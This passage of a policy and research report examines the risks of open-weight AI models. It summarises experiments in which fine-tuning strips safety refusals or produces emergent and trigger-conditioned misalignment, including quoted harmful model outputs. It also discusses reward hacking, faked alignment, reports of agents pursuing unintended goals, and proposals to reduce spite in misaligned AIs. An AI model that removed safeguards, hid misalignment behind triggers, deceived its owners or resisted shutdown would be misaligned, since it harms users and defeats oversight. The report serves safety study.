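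Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually removed from its official page, but copies remained in circulation.

A closed model can be withdrawn after release, as the American government's June order to Anthropic showed. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer worldwide. No order could have withdrawn a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risk from open models, but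 only if governments apply them at the right points.

Suppose a company finds a hidden goal in a model four months after publishing the weights. It can warn people and offer a corrected version, but everyone who has the old one decides whether to replace it. Some will never hear the warning, and others will have built products that work only with the old version. If the company had kept the weights private, it could have corrected the model for all its customers at once.

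However, owners of released copies are also protected because the developer can't change them. AISI counts it as a benefit that a provider can't alter or withdraw an open model people rely on. If a company's next update made its model deceptive, customers of the closed version might all get the deceptive model on the same day, while owners of old open copies would be unaffected.

### Who uses and modifies open models

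A search of press coverage and evaluators' reports found no reliable count of the modified versions of major open models. Such a count would be hard to make because private copies leave no public trace. It would also be hard to interpret, because a public listing may include many near-identical copies or versions merely compressed to fit a smaller computer.

The use of open models is easier to measure. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to many models. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight. Because these customers mostly run models on someone else's servers, the figure shows how many people could find a modified version useful but doesn't measure how many have made one.

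Businesses modify models for specialised tasks, while others publish "abliterated" versions, which no longer refuse harmful requests. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that many of these versions are available on Hugging Face. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology at the University of Staffordshire, told the magazine that abliteration removes refusals without adding new behaviour. The danger from these versions is therefore mainly misuse rather than misalignment.

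Criminals also misuse open models. Ding and Anderson report that, according to researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

Businesses are probably the most important group for the claim about careless developers, because they have legitimate reasons to give a model money, data and access to their systems. A company that trains a model to increase sales may give it goals the company didn't intend, and may also put it in a position to act on them. Experiments are needed to find out how often further training produces unintended goals.

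### Reasons to publish weights

Open weights also make it easier to find problems. Outsiders can study a model's internals without the developer's permission, and AISI says that some of its safety research depends on this. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. An independent researcher would have a better chance of finding a hidden goal in a careless developer's model if the weights were public.

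Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation similarly says in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that everyone can see the flaws in an open model, but that this also allows people to fix them. The argument works better for ordinary software, where engineers can usually find the faulty line and replace it. Nobody fully understands a model's weights, and a fix doesn't reach people who keep the old copy.

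Defenders may need open models in an emergency. Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the July attack because the commercial American models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code. The company's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, says this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. The Hugging Face case only partly supports Delangue, since the closed companies could have given trusted defenders a less restricted version of their models. But a company under attack may not have time to apply for one.

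Open models are also cheap. Cybernews reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools to Chinese open-weight models. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models over the next year. Stopping open releases would therefore cost a lot of people money, which makes any attempt to do so less likely.

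In July, Microsoft, Mistral, Palantir and others signed an open letter saying that open weights strengthen competition and keep AI's gains from concentrating in a few hands. Ion Stoica of Berkeley also doubts that a few companies should control the most powerful systems. He adds that restrictions on American developers probably wouldn't keep comparable models away from malicious people elsewhere.

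Companies that sell closed models gain commercially when governments restrict open ones. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have warned American policymakers about Chinese open models, which undercut their prices. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute fears that regulation could let these companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke of King's College London finds the timing of their calls to slow AI development very suspicious, though she believes they are also genuinely worried about safety.

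The suspicion is reasonable, and it's a good reason not to let these companies write the rules, but it has little bearing on whether the danger is real. AISI sells no models, and it still concludes that releasing models with dangerous abilities creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse. The companies on the other side have interests too, since Mistral publishes open models and Microsoft rents out the computers that run them.

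### The retreat of late 2026

Several Chinese companies became more cautious in the second half of 2026, making it less safe to assume that they will keep publishing models close to the best closed ones. Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' hacking abilities. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, Ding and Anderson report, although Qwen had been one of the most downloaded open model families in the world. In August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 only after carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about flaws in their systems.

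The Chinese government may restrict releases further. The commerce ministry's October draft would ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. It could also restrict the overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models. Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, thinks Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets. That view could limit releases as effectively as concern for safety. A company could hardly publish a model's weights for Chinese users while obeying an export ban, because weights on a public website are available everywhere.

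DeepSeek's December policy sets out when a company might keep a model back. Inc. Russia describes three levels, which DeepSeek assigns separately for hacking, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation and loss of human control:

- Level 1 models are weaker than the best open models in the area. DeepSeek can publish them after standard checks.
- Level 2 models match or beat the best open models but are weaker than the best closed ones. They need a further risk assessment and the ethics committee's approval, and DeepSeek may release them in stages.
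- Level 3 models match or beat the best closed models in at least one area. DeepSeek must establish a sufficient margin of safety before it publishes the weights. If it can't, it may delay the release, publish a different version or limit some of the model's abilities.

DeepSeek would document the margin of safety internally, and the policy's limits rest mainly on expert judgement, so outsiders may struggle to check the company's decisions. It has not withheld any model under the policy. Exame quotes DeepSeek as writing that the question is usually through which channel and on what conditions to release a model, rather than whether to release it. A model could fail the test for publication and still be available through DeepSeek's website, where the company can control how people use it.

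The policy would probably have changed little if it had applied earlier in the year. The best open models were months behind the best closed ones on every measure in the table, so they would mostly have been at Level 2, where the strictest rule doesn't apply. But a single dangerous skill could put a model at Level 3 even if its overall scores were unremarkable.

The levels also move as closed models improve. Suppose DeepSeek builds a model that equals the best closed one at hacking, and withholds the weights. Six months later the best closed model is much better, and DeepSeek's unchanged model now fits the description of Level 2. Unless DeepSeek keeps the original rating or finds some other reason for caution, the policy would have only delayed the release. The delay could still be valuable if defenders used it to fix their systems.

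Only one company has to publish a model of a given ability for the public to have it, so caution at several others doesn't guarantee much. Suppose six companies could each publish such a model, and each independently had an 80% chance of holding it back. The chance that at least one would publish is about 74%. A government ban would be more effective because it would bind every company in the country, but it would have to be strict enough to matter, and companies elsewhere could still publish. OpenAI and Google have both released open-weight models, although these are well below the level of their best closed ones. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models doesn't yet cover open ones.

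Companies may therefore not keep publishing models close to the best. Models about as good as today's best closed ones will probably still be public within a year or so, because a company can wait until models at that level are no longer the best and then publish its own. This would be much less likely if China adopted strict export rules, or if the leading labs made progress that open developers couldn't copy.

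Keeping weights private also does not align a model. If Alibaba and DeepSeek stopped publishing their best systems, thousands of small developers would have weaker models to alter, but the two companies would still have their best systems. Both got an F for existential safety in the summer Index, and either could deploy a misaligned AI through its own website.

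## Experiments: what later training does to a released model

Further training can remove a model's refusals or change its goals. Only an unintended change of goals would support the claim that some careless developer will deploy a misaligned AI, though people often call both kinds of altered model unsafe.

A researcher can distinguish lost refusals from a broader change by asking the altered model two kinds of question. A model that helps someone who asks how to commit fraud has lost its refusals, but if it recommends fraud to someone who only said they were bored, something more has changed. Even that is weak evidence of a goal, because a model can give a harmful answer without pursuing anything. To show that it had a goal, a researcher would have to watch it work towards that goal through long tasks and in varied situations.

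### Lost refusals

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten examples, for under $0.20. Researchers have since proposed dozens of ways to make safeguards harder to remove, but they tested these methods so differently that the results were hard to compare.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set out to fix this with a standard test. The project, led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, covered 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The researchers altered each model using nine methods. Two used harmless data, to imitate a well-meaning developer, and the other seven imitated someone who wants a harmful model. For each pairing of model and method, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that did the most damage.

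The researchers used two measures. The first scores a model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. The second is a general test of knowledge and reasoning. The researchers discarded any altered model that lost more than 10% of its original score on this test. Without that limit, they could have ended up with models that agree to everything but are too damaged to help a criminal. When they ignored the limit, one Qwen model's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%.

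All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one alteration, and the ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The 21 included five versions of a Llama model that other researchers had hardened. The best of these lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it was much less capable to begin with, scoring about 18% on the knowledge test compared with about 45% for the original.

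The University of Waterloo press release *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes the 21 models as among the most popular open-weight models. Most were small, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and far less capable than the open models that trail the best closed ones by only months. In preliminary tests on two larger models, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen reached 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 0.93, so extra size gave no protection in that range. The largest open models are unlikely to be very different, but these tests don't cover them.

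These results all measure lost refusals. A model that scores 0.9 does what a malicious person asks, but the test doesn't show whether it has goals of its own. The results are therefore strong evidence about misuse but almost no evidence about misalignment. They do suggest that trained habits can be easy to remove, which matters for anyone who hopes to train good values into a model.

### Safeguards lost by accident

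Careless developers mostly don't want a harmful model, so experiments with harmless data are closer to their situation. In the TamperBench tests, an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters had an average harmfulness score of 0.35 after training on harmless data, compared with 0.85 after malicious training.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council studied this kind of accident in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). They trained two small open models, one from Meta and one from Mistral, on two widely used collections of general questions and answers, after removing anything related to safety. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests and counted how many the models fulfilled. Both models fulfilled substantially more of them after training on either collection.

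Another experiment tested whether the loss of safety came from the content of the data or from retraining itself. Training the Meta model on its own answers to the same questions reduced its safety much less than training it on answers people had written. New content therefore seems to cause most of the loss, even when that content is harmless. Firms usually fine-tune a model to add new content, so they can't easily avoid the problem.

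The measurements were unstable. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines things like the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, one version fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests and another 82%, a difference of about 40 requests. Scores also varied when they tested the same model several times. A developer that trains one version and tests it once could easily mistake chance variation for an improvement in safety.

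The score can also mislead about how bad the answers are. In one example, the automatic judge counted both models' replies to the same request for hate speech as failures, although the Meta model technically fulfilled it with an essentially harmless reply and the Mistral model's reply was highly toxic.

A model that has lost its refusals by accident behaves in a way its developer didn't intend, but it still helps with harm only when someone asks, so it isn't misaligned in the sense used here. The accident does show that a well-meaning developer can, without noticing, change a model's behaviour on subjects that its training data never mentioned.

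### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, researchers reported that training a model to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. The fullest account is *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026).

Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. In each example, a user asked for ordinary code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw it didn't mention. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. When the researchers asked it about other subjects, it also sometimes asserted that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or suggested hiring a hitman to someone who was tired of their husband.

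Betley and colleagues asked the model eight open-ended questions many times and had another copy of GPT-4o judge the answers, excluding incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model, and close to zero for weaker models.

The researchers also trained several models for comparison:

- Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so learning to program was not the cause.
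- Models trained on the same insecure code, but with a user who asked for it (for a class on security, for example), did not become broadly misaligned either. The apparent intention behind the code seems to matter more than the code.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but they didn't volunteer harm on other subjects in the same way. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicit harmful requests.

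The last comparison is the best experimental evidence for treating lost refusals separately from other changes. Each kind of training produced one problem largely without the other, so a test for one could miss the other. A developer that checked only whether its model still refused to help criminals would probably have approved the insecure-code model.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. The table gives the average score for answers to the same eight questions, where 100 means fully aligned.

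| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 94 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 96 | 68 |
| Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) | 93 | 82 | 61 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | 89 | 84 | 54 |

Training on insecure code did the most harm to all four models. Training on secure code left the OpenAI models unchanged or slightly better, but it lowered the scores of both Qwen models, by 11 and 5 points. So even clean data may not be completely safe, at least for some open models.

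### How common the effect is

The 20% figure comes from questions that the researchers selected after seeing some results. On the 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. That is still far above zero, but a typical user would see much less misbehaviour than the famous examples suggest.

Schreiber and Goldstein trained separate versions of 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each with different random seeds. They gave each version 240 unfinished sentences to complete. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A DeepSeek model trained on secure code finished it with "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

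Training on insecure code again made GPT-4o more misaligned, but only two of the 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned in both runs. Three others showed the effect in only one run. Larger models were generally more susceptible, which is worrying if small developers increasingly start from large open models. Experiments on small models may therefore underestimate the problem.

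Training data other than insecure code can produce misaligned answers in smaller models. Betley and colleagues describe work by other researchers who trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips for extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters. The results of the insecure-code tests on small models therefore apply only to insecure code.

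Most of these datasets are partly artificial, and few businesses would train a model only on bad medical advice. When researchers at OpenAI used incorrect answers written by people, the model became broadly misaligned but was often incoherent, which would make the fault easier to notice. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites a more general objection by Minder and colleagues, who argue that training on narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training and recommend mixing in harmless data.

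Reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing the job, is a more realistic route to misalignment. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found emergent misalignment from reward hacking under realistic conditions. A careless developer might never deliberately train a model on insecure code, but could easily reward it for higher sales or fewer complaints and not notice that it was cheating.

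A developer could also unintentionally make its model misaligned by training it on data that looks harmless. Betley and colleagues asked a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers, then trained GPT-4o on the numbers without the instruction. The trained model gave misaligned answers, most often when the question's format resembled that of the training data. Some of the numbers had bad associations, such as 666, so a careful person might have spotted them, but a small company that buys thousands of examples written by someone else's model might not check.

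### The cause, and whether training can reverse it

The leading explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it reads, and later training determines which of them it acts like. A character who secretly sabotages a customer's code is probably unpleasant in other ways too. So when a developer trains a model to write flawed code without warning the user, the simplest adjustment may be to make the model act like a bad person in general.

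Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They broke a model's internal activity into separate patterns, called features, and compared the features before and after training. The feature they named "toxic persona" controlled emergent misalignment most strongly and could be used to predict whether a model would show it.

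Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. When they strengthened a single feature in an aligned model, it gave misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Adjusting features in misaligned models brought the rate back almost to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

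If the explanation is right, the fault might be easy to repair, because the model would still have its ordinary helpful character. Wang and colleagues reported that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored alignment. Two studies in 2026 gave reasons to doubt that repairs are this simple.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained one Qwen model back and forth between risky and sensible financial advice. At first, 40 sensible examples seemed to realign the model and protect it from further training on bad advice. Then the researchers noticed that the sensible answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and they could misalign the model again. They tested only one model, so this doesn't refute the OpenAI result, but it shows that a trivial feature of the data, such as answer length,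 can make retraining look more effective than it is.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that some fixes for misalignment only hide it. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. It gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 22% when they told it to format its answers like computer code. In another experiment, they trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. These models could also pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a question contained hints of programming.

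An ordinary word can trigger misaligned behavior. One model was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes containing poison. It answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. To find this behavior, a developer would have to think of testing the model with prompts related to fish.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to see itself as a bad character. Anthropic has used this method in its training. In these experiments, the method prevented misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but instructions that resembled the inoculation could bring those answers back, even if the instructions had the opposite meaning. Training conditions closer to Anthropic's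 reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

Another option is to stop training before misalignment appears. Betley and colleagues thought this would not be a simple solution, because their Qwen models were still improving at coding as misalignment grew. Schreiber and Goldstein disagree. In the seven cases where an open model became misaligned, it had learned 93% of the task on average before any significant misalignment appeared. In five of the seven, stopping early would have avoided the problem while keeping at least 90% of the skill. The two findings are compatible if learning the last few per cent of the skill greatly worsens alignment.

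Stopping training early is cheap, but the developer has to test for misalignment during training to know when to stop. The method would therefore help a careful developer with little money much more than one who doesn't test for it.

### Why harmful answers are not yet goals

An AI with a goal takes different actions in different situations to serve that goal, and tries another approach when one fails. If its goal were money, for example, it might flatter a rich user, hide a transfer from an accountant and resume the plan the next morning. When a model says AIs should rule the world, that statement alone doesn't show this kind of behavior.

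In most experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers judge short answers to single questions. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as "diffuse, non-goal-directed" and distinguish it from cases where a model learns the wrong goal in training. They also tested deception and choices in text-based games about ethics, where the insecure-code models did worse than the comparison models. However, they caution that their tests may not predict practical harm.

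The bad character is also inconsistent. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained a Qwen model on six kinds of bad data and asked each version whether it was more like an aligned AI or a misaligned one. The versions trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice almost always chose the misaligned description. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice chose the aligned description every time, although they also gave many harmful answers. If the training had installed a single malicious character with a settled view of itself, the versions would probably have agreed more. A model could be lying about itself, but these models also failed to recognise most of their harmful answers as their own.

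Costa and Vicente found that training on insecure code made models erratic. They had each model answer a morality questionnaire as 100 different characters, asking every question ten times. After this training, a measure of how consistently a model answered as the same character fell by 75% on average. It also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so much of the drop was a side effect of any retraining. But the insecure-code models more often changed their answers by two or more points on the six-point scale, while the secure-code models mostly changed theirs by one.

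Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, flattery and hostility to humans. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misaligned answers could have very different faults. One might mostly invent facts while another gives dangerous advice, and we can't infer from either fault what, if anything, the model is trying to achieve.

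An erratic AI can still do harm. Suppose an AI agent has an independent 20% chance of doing something malicious at each step of a ten-step job. The chance that it does at least one malicious thing is 89%, but the chance that it follows a malicious plan through all ten steps is about one in ten million. Such an AI might ruin its owner's database, but it would be very unlikely to gain lasting influence. However, the steps may not be independent, which would make the danger greater than this suggests. A model that starts acting maliciously may well continue, because its earlier output is part of its input.

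*Alignment midtraining for animals* reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues found that standard alignment training made their model behave well in conversation, but misalignment persisted when it worked as an agent, where a goal would matter most. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems improve, because a system with bad goals may behave well when that is useful to it. The experiments therefore can't rule out hidden goals either.

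The July attack on Hugging Face is arguably better evidence of an unintended goal than any of these experiments, because OpenAI's agents kept up a complicated effort for several days. But those agents came from a leading lab, not from a small company that had altered someone else's model.

A developer who fine-tunes an open model on decent data will probably weaken its refusals but is fairly unlikely to make it broadly misaligned. Flawed data or a reward that the model can cheat makes broad misalignment much more likely, and standard tests may miss it. None of the experiments measures how likely such a model is to also have stable goals, and the argument about careless developers depends on that probability.

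### Defences built in before release

Nobody can supervise a model once its weights are public, so its original developer has to build in any protection beforehand. One approach is tamper-resistant training, which tries to make safeguards hard to remove. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that inventors of such defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of further training, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.

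They tried seven of these defences themselves on three models, and none reliably withstood the full set of attacks without making the model less capable. One defence cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a much weaker attack, which trained the model briefly on slightly harmful data. This defence would not stop a determined criminal, but it might help against accidents, because a careless developer whose data contains a few bad examples resembles the weaker attacker. However, the experiment measured only refusals.

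Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) removed documents related to biological weapons from the text used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. The idea is that a model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, so an attacker only has to remove the refusals. If the model never learned the subject, the attacker has to teach it.

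*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with *Deep Ignorance*, gives a fairly favourable account of the method. Filtering greatly reduced the model's knowledge of the subject and took less than 1% as much computing power as training, but it also removed many harmless documents. It seems to work best for whole areas of science. It has worked less well for narrow topics, and it was ineffective when other researchers tried a version of it on OpenAI's gpt-oss.

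Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved problems, which they divide into five groups:

- **Choosing training data.** Nobody knows how well filtering works across languages and in larger models, or whether a model can work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. Hacking is especially difficult because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.
- **Tamper-resistant training.** Developers need methods that make harmful changes expensive. The paper accepts that enough further training can undo any safeguard.
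- **Testing altered models.** A test of the original model doesn't show what it will do after someone has changed it.
- **Releasing in stages.** A developer can give limited access first, watch for unexpected uses and revise its plans before it publishes the weights.
- **Tracing models after release.** Open models often pass through several developers, any of whom could introduce a fault, and it is hard to find out where the copies go.

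Testing and tracing altered models bear most directly on misalignment. If a company found that a popular open model tended to become misaligned after a common kind of fine-tuning, it would be useful to know which products contained that model.

Filtering out knowledge does much less to improve a model's values. A model that has never read about viruses can still deceive its owner, cheat on its tasks or try to avoid being switched off. Its ignorance limits the damage it could do, so filtering may reduce a misaligned AI's influence, but filtering barely changes the chance that the AI is misaligned.

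Developers could instead filter bad behaviour out of the training data, for example by removing the stories about villains that Vetter and colleagues found, but the protection may not last. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out simple tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, has not produced the durable protection that filtering out scientific knowledge has. This is probably because a tendency is much easier to teach than a science. Teaching a model virology would take a great deal of text, but in the insecure-code experiment, 6,000 short examples were enough to make GPT-4o say that AIs should enslave people.

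## Proposals: better values for AIs that turn out misaligned

A developer that fails to give an AI the goals it intended may still be able to influence which unintended goals the AI has. Some proposals for doing this require only a change to the training data, which a careless company might make unknowingly if someone else prepared the data. Others require the company to monitor its AI and keep its promises to it, which the company is unlikely to do if it doesn't believe its AI could have goals of its own.

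### Finnveden's three aims

In his article for Forethought, Finnveden suggests that a misaligned AI should at least deal with other powerful actors in ways that leave them better off by their own standards, ideally without giving up much itself. These actors might be humans who have lost control of the AI but still have a real chance against it, other misaligned AIs, or even aliens. Several traits might help, including a lack of spite and diminishing returns from resources. Another is the AI's decision theory, the rule by which it chooses. Under some rules, an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose, so it may have a reason to cooperate even with distant agents it will never meet.

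Finnveden's next aim is to give AIs values that people would have some reason to empower. He describes a scheme of Christiano's in which developers simulate AIs that must decide, much as humanity must, whether to hand power to an alien intelligence they have designed. If the simulated AIs empower a cooperative intelligence, the Golden Rule might give people a reason to empower those AIs in turn. Finnveden finds this "incredibly complicated" and doesn't claim it works. He is also sceptical about copying human values into an AI, because a method precise enough to do that could probably make the AI safe as well.

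Finally, he would like misaligned AIs to have some concern for humans. An AI that wants the resources of the accessible universe could leave people the solar system and lose almost nothing. It might do so if it cared even slightly about people getting what they want, or if it had a sense of justice and people had treated AIs well. But distorted concern could be worse than indifference. An AI that wanted people to stay alive but cared about nothing else in their lives might keep them alive in conditions they hated.

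A misaligned AI's concern for humans matters most if that AI ends up deciding what happens to everyone. If the leading labs have succeeded, it is more likely to be one actor among many, some of them much stronger. How it bargains and fights then matters more than what it would do with absolute power, so the traits under Finnveden's first aim are the most relevant to careless developers.

### Why a simple trait might be easier to instil

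Finnveden hopes that developers can give an AI a simple trait, such as a lack of spite, even if alignment fails, because the trait is common among possible AIs. Training is a kind of search through possible AIs, and it can find a common trait without the very precise aim it would probably need to find something as complex as human values.

Suppose, for illustration, that one training run in five produces an AI without spite. A developer that trains ten models and tests them all has an 89% chance of getting at least one such AI. If only one run in a million produces one, ten runs will almost certainly fail. Finnveden calls selecting among models in this way a "hail-mary effort" even for common traits, since the AIs might realise what the developer is testing for and fake it.

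He would rather find out in advance which kinds of training lead to which traits. Researchers could train some models only on zero-sum games, where one player's gain is another's loss, and others on cooperative games as well, then compare how spiteful they are. He doubts that fine-tuning a model to behave well is enough, because the fix may be shallow and work only in situations the developer can test. A trait that appears after a large change to the pretraining data or the model's design is somewhat more likely to hold in unfamiliar situations.

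This favours developers that train their own models and can afford to train several. A small company that fine-tunes an open-weight model can't change the pretraining, so it depends on whatever the original developer did. Finnveden thinks that even for a large developer, the chance to influence many traits makes this research perhaps three times as exciting, not a hundred times.

### Spite

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that aims to reduce suffering caused by AI, has examined spite in detail. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. An AI that punishes a cheat is spiteful if it would do so even when this deterred nobody, but not if its only aim is to deter other cheats.

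The phrase "under some conditions" means that vengefulness and hatred of a particular group also count. This matters because an AI that learns from human behaviour is more likely to pick up vengefulness than general malice, since the wish to punish apparent wrongdoers is found everywhere in humans and the wish to harm people in general is rare.

A spiteful AI might hurt others simply because it wants to, and it might fight when a peaceful deal was available. Suppose, for illustration, that two AIs have to divide 100 units of resources. If they fight, they destroy 40 units, and each has an even chance of winning the other 60. Fighting is therefore worth 30 units to each, and both prefer any split that gives them more than that. Now suppose each AI also loses half a unit of satisfaction for every unit the other gets. Each then needs more than about 43 units to prefer peace, so even this moderate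 amount of spite leaves far fewer splits that both would accept. If each AI minds the other's gains as much as it values its own, each needs more than half, and no split satisfies both.

Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training could produce spite, and they suggest changes that would make most of them less likely:

1. Spite can pay off as a commitment. If other players know that an AI will fight even at great cost to itself, they may give in to it, and training then rewards the spite. This happens in games like Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Developers could leave such games out of training. The effect also depends on other players being able to tell what the AI wants, since a hidden preference can't frighten anyone.
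2. Harming others can be a direct route to a high score. If a developer keeps only the best AI in each group, an AI can win by lowering everyone else's score. The developer could instead judge each AI by its absolute performance.
3. An AI can learn spite by imitating people, who often retaliate when they gain nothing from it. Developers could tell the people who provide examples how to behave in disputes, and filter the data afterwards.
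4. Spite can appear because a lesson generalises badly. Human revenge may have evolved as a deterrent, but people also take revenge on strangers they will never meet again. Something similar could happen if an AI's threats were so effective in training that nobody ever defied them. The AI would never have to carry out a threat, so training would never penalise it for threatening too much. Developers could search for situations that provoke spiteful behaviour and penalise it there.

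Developers could also reward an AI for benefiting others, or replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. Debate, a safety method in which AIs argue against each other and a judge picks the winner, might be an exception because it requires competition.

None of these proposals is ready to use. A developer may want its AI to punish bad behaviour sometimes, so the developer needs a test that can distinguish sensible deterrence from spite. Macé and colleagues say nobody has a good one. Developers would also want evidence that the changes don't make their products worse.

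### Could a less spiteful AI be exploited?

Reducing spite could do harm, because a reputation for spite can protect an AI. A misaligned competitor might offer worse terms to an aligned AI that it knows will never take revenge, and the people the aligned AI serves would lose out.

Macé and colleagues take seriously the risk that a competitor will exploit an AI made less spiteful, but they expect the effect to be small. A competitor can exploit the change only if it learns of it, and it may know little about what shaped the other AI's preferences, or may already have committed to a strategy. The measures are also most likely to make a difference when alignment has failed, in which case the less spiteful AI is itself misaligned and people have less reason to mind if it gets a bad deal. On balance, the researchers think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm.

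Their last argument is weaker if the leading labs succeed. A lab that removed spite from its own models would then be changing aligned AIs, the ones that people don't want competitors to exploit. The benefit would have to come from other developers who built on those models or copied the method. The argument about competitors' ignorance would still apply, but a lab that publishes its methods for others to copy also tells competitors what it has done.

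### Doubts about shaping the goals of a misaligned AI

The three researchers are less sure that anyone can shape the values of an AI that turns out misaligned. They consider two accounts of how an AI gets its goals.

On one account, early events in training have lasting effects. The AI first picks up rough motives that earn it rewards, such as a motive to harm players that compete with it. At some point these motives harden into a stable goal. The AI then understands its training well enough to behave as its trainers want until it can pursue that goal freely. To reduce spite in such an AI, researchers would need to predict which early motives a given kind of training produces and whether any spite in those motives will carry over into the final goal.

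On the other account, the AI's final goal depends on the scoring rule and on which solutions neural networks tend to find, and the order of events makes little difference. A less spiteful rule could help, but only if the AI adopts something close to that rule as its own goal and keeps it in new situations. If networks instead tend to develop hidden goals and fake good behaviour, changing the rule would achieve little.

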